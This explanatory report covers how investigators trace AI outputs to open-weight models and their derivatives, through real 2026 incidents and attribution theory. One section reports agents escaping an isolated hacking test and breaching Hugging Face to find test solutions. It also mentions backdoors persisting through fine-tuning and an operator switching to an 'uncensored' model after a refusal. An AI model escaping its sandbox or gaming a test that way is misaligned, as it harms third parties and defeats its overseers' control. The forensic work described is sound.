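# Tracing AI outputs to the model that produced them when open models are copied, fine-tuned and merged

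## What does it mean to trace an output to an open model?

Model attribution means working out which AI model produced a given text, image or other output. It is hardest for open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of these models, which are the learned numbers that determine how they behave. Alibaba, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot AI all release models this way. Other people then retrain, shrink or blend them and publish the results, mostly on the hosting site Hugging Face. Each result is a derivative, and its lineage is the record of which models went into it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares the tools for tracing models to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, because both are useful even though people can evade them with some effort.

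Suppose an incident responder at a government agency has a machine-written message that persuades people to hand over their bank details. She has to decide whom to warn, what to withdraw from circulation, and which related models to test for the same behaviour. Those decisions depend on three separate questions: which model produced the text, what that model was made from, and who was running it.

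Answering one of these questions doesn't necessarily answer the others. Even if the responder learns exactly which model wrote the message, thousands of people may have the same file, and any of them could have run it. If the police find the person, his laptop may contain a model with a meaningless name and no history. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes the job of model forensics as answering "What model is this?" and identifying how it has been modified since release. Finding the operator mostly relies on server records, payments and ordinary detective work.

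A responder can often trace an output from a closed model without forensic analysis. Closed models generally reach users through an interface that the deployer controls, as Casper and colleagues point out, so the company can check who its customers are and watch for misuse. It can also log every request and reply, and searching the log for the offending message would identify both the model and the account. This assumes that the company kept the log, that nobody rewrote the message much afterwards, and that the responder knows which company to ask, although the number of possible companies is limited.

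No such central record exists for an open model. When Willison (2026) wrote about Moonshot's Kimi K3 in late July 2026, seven providers were already offering it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Each provider sees only its own customers, not the people who run the model at home. An open model is also harder to withdraw. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous one. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which had over 3 million downloads a month by Casper and colleagues' count. The UK AI Security Institute notes that halting downloads of a released model can still slow its spread, but copies already downloaded keep working.

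### How one model becomes many

In an invented family of five models, a developer trains the first, B, from random starting values on a very large body of text. B is the base model, and the other four all derive from it in some way.

To make F, a fine-tune of B, somebody takes B's weights and continues training them on a smaller collection of text, such as legal documents or persuasive messages. Any weight may change, though usually not by much. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes less computing power and memory because it leaves the original weights alone and learns a small add-on. If W is one of the model's tables of weights, LoRA learns two thin tables, U and V, and replaces W with W + UV. For a table of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, an add-on of rank 64 (the shorter dimension of U and V) holds about 524,000 numbers, roughly 3% of the 16.8 million in the original.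 F's maker can publish the add-on by itself, as a small file that works only with B, or add it to B's weights and publish the full model.

M is a merge of F with another fine-tune of B. In the simplest case, its maker averages the two models' weights without any further training, so a weight of 0.40 in F and 0.44 in the other parent becomes 0.42 in M. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes merging from the older practice of running several models side by side and pooling their answers, because merging produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than either parent. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that combining fine-tunes of one shared base is by far the most common kind of merging among open-source developers, who often have no access to the data behind the models they combine. The maker of M may therefore not know what went into it.

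Q is a 4-bit copy of B. Quantization saves memory by storing each weight at lower precision, here as one of sixteen levels with a scale shared by a block of neighbouring weights. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 15 GB at its usual precision. The 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B that Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) used in *modelDNA*, a tool for checking lineage from weights, took up 4.4 GB.

S is the odd one out. Its maker collected B's answers to a great many prompts and trained a fresh model to imitate them. This is distillation, with B as the teacher and S as the student. S may sound like B and make B's mistakes, but it started from its own random values, and its weights have no connection to B's. (Had its maker started from a copy of B, S would share weights with B as well, and would count as a fine-tune too.)

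| Model | How its maker produced it | Does it share weights with B? |
|---|---|---|
| F | Further training of B | Yes, slightly shifted |
| M | Average of F and another fine-tune of B | Yes, through both parents |
| Q | B stored at 4-bit precision | Yes, rounded |
| S | New model trained on B's outputs | No |

The last row matters to the responder because a model can pass on faults through its weights or its outputs. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 ways in which one model or dataset can shape another, and separates adaptation of weights (including fine-tuning, LoRA, merging and quantization) from distillation. As an example of a fault passed on through weights, it cites researchers who planted backdoors, hidden triggers for bad behaviour, in Qwen and Llama models and still found the vulnerability after fine-tuning. For outputs, it cites an early version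 of Anthropic's Claude 4, which trained by accident on false statements that Claude 3 had generated and then repeated them. So if B has a dangerous fault, all four of its relatives need testing. A comparison of weights can find F, M and Q but will always miss S, a limit that Bin Adil and Aamir state for their own tool and for every other weight-based method.

These relationships are easy to find in commercial products. In August 2026 the legal software company Harvey introduced Tenet, a model for long legal tasks, and named its parent model at launch. Harvey's *Tenet Research Preview* describes Tenet as Kimi K3 with further training through a rank-64 LoRA across the whole network. LoRA takes less compute than full fine-tuning, but this training still took about 150 high-end GPUs and two months. Moonshot's Kimi site also lists Tenet as a K3 derivative. Tenet is proprietary, as The Next Web's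 *Harvey’s first in-house model for legal work is here* notes, so it is a closed model derived from an open one. Harvey can keep records of what Tenet writes, but a responder who had traced a text only as far as Kimi K3 would have no particular reason to ask Harvey.

Others have been less forthcoming. When the coding company Cursor released Composer 2 earlier in 2026, it advertised the model's price and speed but left out its origin. Cursor acknowledged building it on Kimi K2.5 only after being found out, according to 爱范儿's *OpenAI亲儿子反水，认中国模型做「赛博义父」* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology press. The same report describes a real model that is at least close to S. The start-up Thinking Machines trained Inkling from scratch but used text generated by Kimi K2.5 to begin the fine-tuning. Kimi influenced both Tenet and Inkling, but only Tenet contains its weights.

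### How exact an answer is, and what the investigator can examine

An output can be traced to a family, a base model or a checkpoint, in order of increasing precision. A family is a line of releases such as Qwen or Llama, along with whatever people have built on them. A base model is one member of that line, such as B in the invented case. A checkpoint is one particular saved set of weights, such as F as its maker uploaded it on a given day, rather than the version from a week later. Knowing the family is enough to warn the original developer. The responder needs to know the base model to list the descendants to test, and the checkpoint to ask a hosting site to take something down, because otherwise the site may remove the wrong file.

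The word "family" has more than one meaning here, which can confuse readers. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) count every separately trained base model as the head of its own family, so two sizes of Qwen1.5 belong to different families, although most people would call both of them Qwen.

Sometimes the evidence is enough to identify the model family but not the checkpoint. A fine-tune of one version of Mistral-7B can match two versions almost equally well because they are closely related, and Bin Adil and Aamir's tool then reports a tie. That seems right, because identifying the family still narrows the search, and an investigator does harm only by claiming to know the checkpoint.

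How far an investigator can trace an output depends heavily on her access to the model. With text access, she has only the output, as the responder with the fraudulent message does at first. With query access, she has found a running service and can ask it the same questions she asks known models, then compare the replies. With weight access, she has the model's files, so she can compare its weights directly with those of other models, and also run it and question it as often as she likes.

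Even access to the weights does not automatically settle lineage. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) observes that most measures of similarity between two models give the same value whichever model comes first, so they can show that B and F are related without showing which is the parent. The responder needs to know which is the parent because a fault that began in F concerns F and its descendants, including M, while a fault that began in B concerns everyone who has built on B.

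### How many candidates there are

Bin Adil and Aamir put the number of model repositories on Hugging Face at about 2.9 million in July 2026, and the site's own counter has shown 2,977,069. *Beyond Visibility and Technical Reuse* (2026) reports a snapshot from the same year with about 2.56 million. Not all of these are language models, and many are little used. Hugging Face's spring report on open source (2026) found that about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most popular accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. A sensible responder would start with the popular ones, but a person who wants to cause harm can pick a model that almost nobody else has downloaded, or make a new one.

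A single model family can have more than 100,000 derivatives, though estimates vary widely. For Alibaba's Qwen, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 in March 2026, or over 200,000 if every model tagged Qwen is included. Its August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, put the number at 151,448, with 180 to 210 added each day. Alibaba says there are more than 300,000, according to Fortune (2026). The counts probably differ more because of how a derivative is defined than because of counting errors.

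Most Qwen derivatives are small add-ons. A monthly table on Hugging Face divides 134,553 of them into 94,320 adapters (LoRAs and similar), 28,908 fine-tunes, 9,564 quantized copies and a remainder. Its column for merges contains only zeros for every organisation listed, so the table cannot be counting them. Laufer and colleagues, who analysed 1.86 million models, found merges considerably rarer than other derivatives. They expect that if merging becomes more popular, nearly all models could end up joined in one web of descent.

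In their snapshot, IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives. Five fine-tunes and thirteen quantized copies came directly from the base model, and only two of those eighteen had descendants of their own. The tree was five generations deep, while some lines elsewhere on the site run to nearly 40 generations.

All of this depends on what uploaders choose to declare. The field on Hugging Face for a model's parent is optional, and nobody verifies it. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of models name a parent. This implies that more than 70% name none, although some of those were trained from scratch and have no parent to name. Bin Adil and Aamir cite the same paper for the claim that over 60% of models document no parentage, but the paper gives that figure for models with no documentation at all. The figure is open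 to doubt, since Laufer and colleagues found a model card, the standard descriptive page, for 67% of models a few months later. When a derivative does have a card, it tends to be about half as long as its parent's.

### Error rates and candidate lists

Since the records are so patchy, an investigator has to rely on tests, which make mistakes. Suppose a test scores how closely a text matches F and flags any text that scores above a threshold. Researchers try it on 100 texts that F wrote and 1,000 that other models wrote, and it flags 80 of F's texts and 10 of the others. Its true positive rate, the share of real matches that it finds, is 80%. Its false positive rate, the share of non-matches that it wrongly flags, is 1%. A higher threshold would lower both rates, so neither means much without the other. Researchers therefore often set the threshold to give a false positive rate of 1% and report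 the true positive rate at that threshold. They write this as “TPR at 1% FPR”, which is 80% in this example.

If a test with a false-match rate of one in a hundred is run on the responder's one message for each of the 151,448 Qwen derivatives, she should expect about 1,500 false matches, along with an 80% chance of flagging the right model. The number of false matches could be higher, because a rate measured on unrelated models will be too low for F's siblings, whose output resembles F's. Bin Adil and Aamir regard a false accusation as the worst mistake a lineage tool can make. Their tool names a parent only when it estimates the probability at 0.90 or above, and between 0.50 and 0.90 it reports only a resemblance to the family.

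The list of candidates can also mislead. Suppose S wrote the message, but the responder has only B, F and M on her list. A closed-set method assumes that the true source is on the list, so it must pick one of the three, probably B, the model that S learned to imitate. An open-set method can return "none of these". Closed-set tests are easier to build and produce higher scores, but they suit an incident only when something else has already narrowed the candidates. Horwitz and colleagues point out that public repositories hold only a fraction of the world's models, and that companies and laboratories keep many more in private stores. The responder's message may have come from a model that its maker never uploaded anywhere.

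## How have investigators identified the model in real incidents?

In the main incidents that investigators wrote up in 2026, they identified the model from files, logs and account records rather than from its output.

### Files that operators left exposed

One case came to light because the attacker's AI agent made a mistake. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a Chinese-speaking operator who used DeepSeek, a Chinese open-weight model, to look for vulnerable computers. The operator ran it through Hermes Agent, an open-source framework that lets a model use a terminal and other tools, and sent it instructions over Telegram. When carrying out one instruction, the agent started a file server in the operator's home directory instead of a separate folder. That exposed the operator's scripts, settings, session logs and API keys, the passwords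 programs use to reach hosted models.

The settings connected Hermes Agent to DeepSeek's hosted service, and the logs were consistent with this. The log of a session on 7 May 2026 showed the model choosing targets, downloading published attack code and switching to a different product when the first one didn't work. The operator had tried to hide other evidence and never meant to publish the settings or logs, so there is little reason to suspect a forgery. This is strong evidence that the model belonged to the DeepSeek family, but Unit 42 gives no version, so it doesn't identify the checkpoint. The company could presumably identify it, since the requests went through its servers.

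A model's name in a settings file is weak evidence on its own. On the same server, the operator had also configured GPT-5.4, Claude Opus, GLM-5, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax. The history for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had only ten entries, mostly connection tests. Unit 42 found that the operator had given Codex, OpenAI's equivalent, full access to the folders that held the attack code, but it recovered no conversations and could not verify that the operator had used Codex. OpenAI supplied some of the missing evidence from its own records. Its safeguards had refused requests, and it had disabled an account that it believes was linked to the campaign.

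The operator caused the damage that Unit 42 confirmed, using conventional tools by hand to steal data from three organisations and run commands on 11 other systems. The attacks that DeepSeek ran by itself failed because the targets' settings blocked them. It is true that the attacker used DeepSeek, but a responder who knew only that would probably blame the model for the wrong part of the attack.

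Researchers at the security company Hunt.io made a similar find in June 2026. *Claude Code and DeepSeek Powered Chinese Cyber Espionage Campaign* (Paganini, 2026) reports that they followed a distinctive web-server header to 13 servers in Hong Kong and found an open directory of 2,431 files on one of them. Logs in the directory showed Claude Code and DeepSeek in use. *Chinese Hackers Embed Claude Code and DeepSeek in AI-Powered Government Cyberattacks* (Cyber Security News, 2026) gives the version as DeepSeek-v4-pro. This is more exact than Unit 42's identification, but it still names a product, not a particular set of weights.

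Such leftovers are common. Talos, Cisco's security research group, has collected many of the prompt logs that coding tools save on their users' machines. These logs do not always connect the model to the crime. One operator who hijacked other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency had AI tools throughout his servers, but the conversations Talos recovered were about system administration and did not show a model building or deploying the mining software. In another case, a model refused to help attack apps on Telegram, and the operator switched to one Talos describes only as "uncensored". Such models are often open models fine-tuned to remove refusals, so this may be a case where the parent model mattered and the model's name would not have revealed it.

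TeamT5, a Taiwanese security research firm, had less complete evidence when it reported on Chinese state-linked groups in August 2026. According to NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, a syndicated Bloomberg article, the firm had obtained scripts and logs from the groups' operations. It said that Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to write attack code, and that Teleboyi used it to collect 1,000 internet addresses and map a company's domains. It said that Huapi, which attacked a Taiwanese company's email system, used a Chinese model that was probably DeepSeek. The researchers said they could not always identify the model.

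The article doesn't explain why the model was "probably" DeepSeek. TeamT5's chief analyst calls DeepSeek the AI of choice for Chinese hackers, and if that belief is part of the reasoning, the attribution partly repeats what the researchers already expected. If 70% of such groups used DeepSeek, someone who guessed DeepSeek every time without checking the logs would be right in 70% of cases, and each published guess would make DeepSeek look more popular. The same doubt applies to TeamT5's remark that it has yet to record an incident involving Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for hackers to run. Some of its cases have no named model, and hackers could have used K3 in those.

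The article also describes a separate find by the security firm CyCraft, based on screenshots in a public shared drive. The screenshots show the work of a start-up of about ten people that sells hacking tools. During an attack on a Western think tank, the hackers asked ChatGPT to help decrypt a stolen database of Signal messages. A screenshot of a chat window is good evidence of which product was used, but not necessarily of which model version.

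### How two investigations met over the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, shows that a victim may be unable to identify the model from its own records. The company used a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions to reconstruct the timeline and work out which credentials the attacker had touched. It also concluded that an autonomous agent framework had run the whole campaign. It still did not know which model was involved, or whether the model was hosted or open-weight.

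OpenAI identified its own models as the source of the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company was testing the models' hacking ability in an isolated environment. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face because they inferred that solutions to the test might be stored there. OpenAI did not know its models were responsible when it first contacted Hugging Face, as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. OpenAI dates that contact to 17 July, a day later than Willison (2026) does in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

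On 19 July a monitoring system alerted OpenAI to what its agents were doing inside its own systems. The next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored in an account at a third company, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the network name of one of OpenAI's servers.

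These matches leave little doubt, and none relied on how a model writes or behaves, but they identified a company rather than a particular model. Only OpenAI could identify the models, because it knew which one each of its agents was running on. In its first public statement, OpenAI blamed "a combination" of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model, Fortune (2026) reported. By August, it could say that the unreleased model had carried out the main chain of the attack, while one GPT-5.6 agent had repeated an exploit on a different server and another had copied rows from a private dataset. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that reviewed the incident, counted about 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, in experiments that ran several models at once. In an incident like this, the model responsible can differ from one action to the next.

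OpenAI then had to search its own storage for related models that it had made. It reported that all workloads from the unreleased model's family had been shut down by 23 July. It stopped training and running derivative models on 25 July, and found and shut down one more checkpoint from the family on 29 July.

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) observes that Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic and ask it to step in. Attribution depended on a second investigation, which started for unrelated reasons and happened to reach the same credentials. There would have been no second investigation if a stranger had run an open-weight model on a home computer.

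### Model names and keys inside malware

Some malware sends requests to a language model while it runs, and such programs usually contain the model's name. PromptLock, a proof of concept for ransomware, is the clearest example with an open-weight model. SonicWall found that it stores prompts and sends them to gpt-oss:20b, which writes the attack scripts as the malware runs. Splunk's *PromptLock PoC Ransomware* names the same model, citing earlier reverse engineering.

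The model name in the code shows which model the malware's author requested, but a different one may have produced the output. PromptLock sends its requests through the interface of Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own hardware, and whoever runs the Ollama server can load a modified copy under the same name. A hosted model's name can also be ambiguous. Google describes PROMPTFLUX as experimental malware that requests new code from Google's Gemini to help it evade antivirus software. It specifies "gemini-1.5-flash-latest", which selects whichever stable release is current, so the same file could have used different versions in different months.

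A product name can also be misleading. Criminals sold Xanthorox as a custom AI, but Google found that it ran on several commercial products, including Gemini, as Infosecurity Magazine reports in *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*. Network traffic that looks like requests to a language model may also be something else, since Akamai discovered malware that disguises its communications this way.

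An API key can be more useful than a model name, because it leads to an account, and the provider can look up what that account requested. In *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro describe how their team at the security company SentinelOne searched a year of files on VirusTotal, a site where people upload suspicious software. They looked for strings with the format of a provider's keys and for prompts stored in programs. They found over 6,000 different keys in more than 7,000 files. The team also discovered MalTerminal, possibly the earliest known malware that uses a language model.

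Most of the 7,000 files were harmless programs whose developers had accidentally leaked their keys, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*. Criminals can use leaked keys, so a key found in malware is weaker evidence against its owner, who may be another victim.

Stored model names and keys help only with malware that contacts a model as it runs, and little of that seems to reach real targets. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 of them on its customers' computers, in records that end in June 2025. Seven of the 12 were variants of FunkSec, a ransomware strain that several researchers think was written partly with a language model. Once a model has written the code, the finished program doesn't need to contact it and may contain no trace of its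 name. Unit 42 cites the pace of development, seven builds in six days, as a sign that a model helped, but doesn't identify the model.

### Did anyone use a fingerprint or a watermark?

In the incidents described here, investigators identified the model from settings, logs, screenshots, strings in programs, or the provider's records. None of these attributions is known to rest on a watermark, a planted fingerprint or a classifier of writing style. OpenAI's routine misuse reports fit the same pattern. Its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) links posts on X to text and images that a group of users made with ChatGPT, and describes what else those users asked for.

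FunkSec is the closest to a counterexample, because researchers inferred the use of AI from the product and how quickly it was developed. But they concluded only that some model had helped, not which one. TeamT5's conclusion that the model was "probably DeepSeek" could rest on the output, but the only evidence the article mentions is scripts and logs.

In most of these cases investigators had better evidence and no reason to try fingerprints or watermarks, so the cases don't show that those methods would have failed. The sample is also skewed toward careless operators. When an operator leaves a directory open to the internet, the published report names the model. A careful operator's model may be among those TeamT5 could not identify, or the case may not be reported at all. Ordinary evidence about the operator may also become scarcer. Uren (2026), in *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are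 Getting Interesting*, expects AI-written malware to make it much harder to group attacks by the habits of the people behind them.

### What an investigator can conclude with different access

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) tries to standardise such investigations. It divides the work into collecting, preserving, analysing and reporting on evidence, and argues that the investigator's level of access determines what is possible at each stage.

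| Access | What the investigator has | What she can do with it | How firm the conclusion is |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box (full) | Weights, training data and training records | Compare weights, trace behaviour to training data, check for backdoors and watermarks | High: a causal account that others can reproduce |
| Grey-box (partial) | Logs, prompts, settings and records of the agent's actions, but no weights | Reconstruct the sequence of events and replay parts of it | Medium: a partial reconstruction and a probable cause |
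| Black-box (none) | Inputs, outputs and timing | Question the system, or train a stand-in model on its answers and study that | Low: hardest to defend in court |

In their running example, an AI assistant at a financial firm starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that made the model has white-box access and can check whether somebody poisoned the training data. The financial firm has grey-box access, so it can search its logs for a malicious instruction but cannot look inside the model. An outside regulator sees only the bad advice and must infer the cause from the system's behaviour. The three may justifiably reach conclusions of different strength about the same incident.

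Open-weight models don't fit this scheme exactly. The developer usually keeps the training data and records, so an outside investigator has only part of what white-box access includes. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe their three levels as idealised and allow for mixtures like this.

They also advise investigators to collect the most short-lived evidence first. The text a model is processing and the numbers in its memory can disappear within moments, while the weights stay on the disk. With hosted models, investigators should save the exchanges, their times and the stated version. But the provider may update the model without notice, and there is no established way to prove afterwards which version answered on a given day. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list this as an open problem. PROMPTFLUX's "latest" tag is an example, because it doesn't identify a fixed version.

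The confidence levels are judgements, not measured error rates, and they mainly concern why a system misbehaved. Their order can change when the question is which model it was. Unit 42, for example, identified DeepSeek convincingly from grey-box evidence. Police who seize a laptop containing a model's complete weights have far better access to the model, but without logs they would struggle to show that it wrote a particular message.

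### Tracing an agent to its owner

The victim of an AI agent can see what the agent does, and the company that hosts the model can see which account is paying for it, but neither can link the agent's actions to the account. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to link them while the agent is still active.

Suppose the fraudulent message about bank details came from an agent that also reads the replies. The responder answers it and includes a made-up reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19. The agent passes her reply to its model, so the code ends up in the logs of whichever company hosts that model. She gives the company the code and a narrow time window, and it searches its logs for the code to identify the session and account. Chocron and colleagues call a planted signal like this a canary. They report near-perfect detection with distinctive strings when the operator isn't trying to evade detection.

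A criminal could rewrite every incoming message before the model sees it, which would destroy the code. For such cases, Chocron and colleagues use semantic canaries, which are features of the content that the agent needs for its task. A canary could be an unusual combination of topic and tone on a phone call, or a combination of subject, layout and style on a web page. Removing these features makes the agent worse at its job because it relies on the information in them.

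A single feature of this kind will appear in many innocent requests, so the authority chooses several at random and the company looks for requests that contain enough of them. If each feature appeared independently in one request in ten, five would appear together by chance in one request in 100,000. A company that handled a million requests in the time window would still find about ten innocent matches, so the protocol only identifies candidates for investigation.

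Tracing an agent with a canary doesn't require the operator's cooperation, but it does require help from the company hosting the model and from an authority that company trusts, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. The company must keep logs that connect each request to an account, search them when asked, and avoid tipping off the operator. The authority must make the request and plant the canary where the agent will read it. It may also need to ask several companies, because at the start it often won't know which one hosts the model. A match could still lead to a middleman. In Unit 42's case, the operator reached Claude Code and Codex through a third-party proxy, and in a setup like that the account may belong to the proxy's owner.

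The method would have only partly suited the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face could have planted a code in systems it controlled that the agents were reading, but only during the attack. It would also have needed to think of asking OpenAI, and OpenAI would have had to search its internal tests as well as its customers' requests.

The protocol covers open-weight models when a company such as OpenRouter or Fireworks AI hosts them. Chocron and colleagues exclude agents whose models run entirely on the operator's own infrastructure, because no company has a log to search. They argue that the exclusion matters little, since even malicious operators mostly prefer hosted models because they are convenient and capable. That is plausible for now, and TeamT5's view that Kimi K3 costs too much for hackers to run supports it. But the operator in Talos's study who switched to an uncensored model got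 what he wanted from it, and operators have more reason to leave hosted services the more they have to hide.

An attacker could also send requests to a model on a stranger's computer. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* describes Ollama servers, many on home internet connections, whose owners have opened them to the whole internet by changing one setting. Investigators may find no useful logs on such a server and no abuse team to ask.

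The protocol cannot find the owner when the model runs on the attacker's own machine. If the attacker rents the machine, the compute provider may have billing records. Although Chocron and colleagues do not propose this, a canary could still help if police later seize the computer and the agent saved its conversations. The planted code would then connect that computer to the exchange with the victim.

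## Is it possible in principle to tell which model wrote a text?

An investigator without logs or account records may have only the text. Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle (2024) argue in *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* that this may not be enough, however much text she has, because some sets of models cannot be told apart by their output. They call their setting realistic and conclude that governments should rely less on attribution after an incident and more on watermarks, usage logs and limits on release. The proof is sound, but it depends on an unusual rule about how the investigator gets her samples. With random samples, the same models are easy to tell apart, though other obstacles remain.

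### Identification in the limit

The argument uses a framework that E. M. Gold introduced in 1967 to study whether anyone could learn a language from examples alone. A language here is a set of strings, and Cebrian and colleagues treat a model as the set of all the texts it can produce. The investigator has a list of candidate models and sees an endless sequence of texts from one of them, in which every text that model can produce appears at least once. After each text, she names a candidate that could have produced everything so far. She identifies the model in the limit if, from some point on, she always names the right one, whatever order the texts come in.

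She may not know that she has reached that point. *Identification of Probabilities* (Vitányi and Chater, 2017) compares this to telling a driver to turn right at the last intersection without saying which intersection is the last.

If the list of candidate models is finite and each model is treated as a set of texts, an investigator can eventually identify the source. Suppose one candidate can produce everything another can, plus some extra texts. She names the smaller one until an extra text appears, which must happen eventually if the larger one is the source. Dana Angluin showed in 1980 that identification requires a finite "tell-tale" set of texts for each candidate. This set must rule out every other candidate whose output is only part of that candidate's output.

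An infinite list of candidates may have no such evidence. Suppose one candidate produces strings of the letter x of any length, and for every number k another produces only strings of up to k letters. If the longest string so far has 50 letters, the source could be the unlimited model or the one that stops at 50, and the same problem arises at every length. Cebrian and colleagues think that fine-tuning creates a list like this, because somebody could train a model to output any finite collection of texts and nothing else. That seems doubtful, since a fine-tuned model can normally write far more than its training examples, and the number of models in existence is finite at any moment.

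The remaining two cases attach a probability to each string. Attribution still fails for an infinite list of models, since the list can include the ladder. The new theorem shows that attribution can also fail for a finite list, even one with only two models.

In the counterexample, both models produce strings of x of every length from one upwards. A string of length n has a baseline probability of 1/2ⁿ. The first model multiplies the baseline by 3/4 when n is odd and by 3/2 when n is even, while the second multiplies it by 5/4 when n is odd and by 1/2 when n is even. The only resulting difference is that the first model produces an odd-length string half the time and the second does so five times in six. Because both models can produce every string, an adversary can show the investigator the same sequence of x, xx, xxx and so on, whichever model is the source. No method can then identify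 the source from the sequence.

The theorem follows almost directly from the rule, because the two models differ only in how often they produce each string, and the rule lets the adversary hide that difference. Cebrian and colleagues argue that this setting is the most favourable one for an investigator, so if attribution fails there it must fail in practice. That doesn't follow, because the setting gives her unlimited text but also an opponent who arranges it. A real investigator has much less text, but often nobody has arranged it to mislead her. Cebrian and colleagues acknowledge that random samples could reveal the difference in frequency over time.

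### How quickly random samples settle the question

Telling which of two models wrote a text would not take long. Each string is evidence for one model or the other, and its strength is the ratio of the probabilities that the two models assign to it. The natural logarithm of that ratio gives the evidence in nats, which can be added across samples. Odds of 1,000 to 1 correspond to 6.9 nats.

| Length of string | Probability under first model | Probability under second model | Ratio, first to second | Evidence for the first |
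|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 1/2 | 5/6 | 0.6 | −0.51 nats |
| Even | 1/2 | 1/6 | 3 | +1.10 nats |

If the first model is the source, half the strings are odd and half even, so each sample gives on average 0.29 nats of evidence in its favour. If the second is the source, the average is 0.24 nats the other way. Statisticians call this average the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Dividing 6.9 by these figures gives about 24 samples in the first case and 29 in the second. Some investigations would need more samples by chance, but still a finite number.

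The first 24 strings in the adversary's sequence include 12 of odd length and 12 of even length. An investigator who mistook them for a random sample would calculate odds of about 1,160 to 1 in favor of the first model, even if the second had produced them. The lack of repeated strings should make her suspicious, because a random sample from either model would contain the string x many times.

Vitányi and Chater prove that a learner who sees independent random samples will identify the right distribution with probability 1, even from an infinite list of candidates. The proof requires that a computer program can list the candidates and calculate their probabilities. The learner compares the observed frequencies with each candidate, and eventually the best match stops changing. They point out that the negative results often depend on texts "precisely designed to mislead any putative learner".

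This works only if the investigator knows how likely each candidate is to produce each text. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, consider a learner who gets random samples but knows only which texts each candidate can produce. The learner can still identify the right candidate from a finite list if no two candidates can produce exactly the same set of texts, but an infinite list must meet Angluin's condition. According to *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025), a weaker condition is enough if the learner can name a shortlist instead of a single candidate, but random samples don't help if the list of candidates fails that condition too. Anyone who has downloaded an open model can calculate its probabilities, so the problem mainly concerns closed models and derivatives that the investigator doesn't have.

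### Does the growing number of models make attribution hopeless?

Cebrian and colleagues also argue that the list of candidates is growing too fast to search. A later version of their paper counts 359 models and 112 datasets up to January 2025 and estimates the number of candidates as

N = C + O(1 + D)

where C is the number of closed models, O the number of open ones and D the number of datasets. Each open model counts once as released and once for every dataset that somebody could fine-tune it on, so 112 datasets turn one open model into 113 candidates. By 2025 N had passed 30,000, and it was doubling about every half-year. If a fine-tune can combine up to three datasets, the total approaches 10 million and doubles every 0.28 years.

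They call N a lower bound, but it counts possible models rather than existing ones. However, it leaves out merges, quantized copies and private data. In August 2026, Hugging Face's count of Qwen derivatives alone was already five times N.

The evidence needed grows slowly with the number of candidates. If N candidates are equally likely at first, and the investigator wants odds of 1,000 to 1 for the right one against all the others together, she needs about ln N + 6.9 nats of evidence against each rival. That is 17.2 nats for 30,000 candidates and 17.9 for 60,000, because doubling the list adds only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The nearly 3 million repositories on Hugging Face would require about 21.8. If every rival were as easy to rule out as the second model in the counterexample, she would need about 59, 61 and 75 samples for the three lists.

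Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, prove a similar result for language models, where the probability of each token (a word or part of a word) depends on all the tokens before it. Their test takes two lists of known models and chooses the list containing the model that gives the text the highest probability. Both kinds of error fall exponentially as the text gets longer, and adding models to a list adds only a logarithmic term to the length of text required. Li, Gao and Feng (2026), in *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models*, find similar scaling for watermarks, with the text needed to trace a watermark to one of N users growing with log N.

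Computing power is not much of an obstacle in a single incident either, and a responder with one message would have more trouble obtaining the models than running them. Cebrian and colleagues put the combined size of the known models at 22 trillion parameters. They calculate that Frontier, an American supercomputer, could score a text of 100,000 tokens against all of them in about 1.3 seconds, if it ran at peak speed and needed one operation per parameter per token. Real scoring would take several times longer, and including 113 versions of every model would multiply the time again, but it would still finish within minutes or tens of minutes. They estimate that checking everything Americans generate in a year would take far longer, 200 years.

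### Close relatives, missing models and selected text

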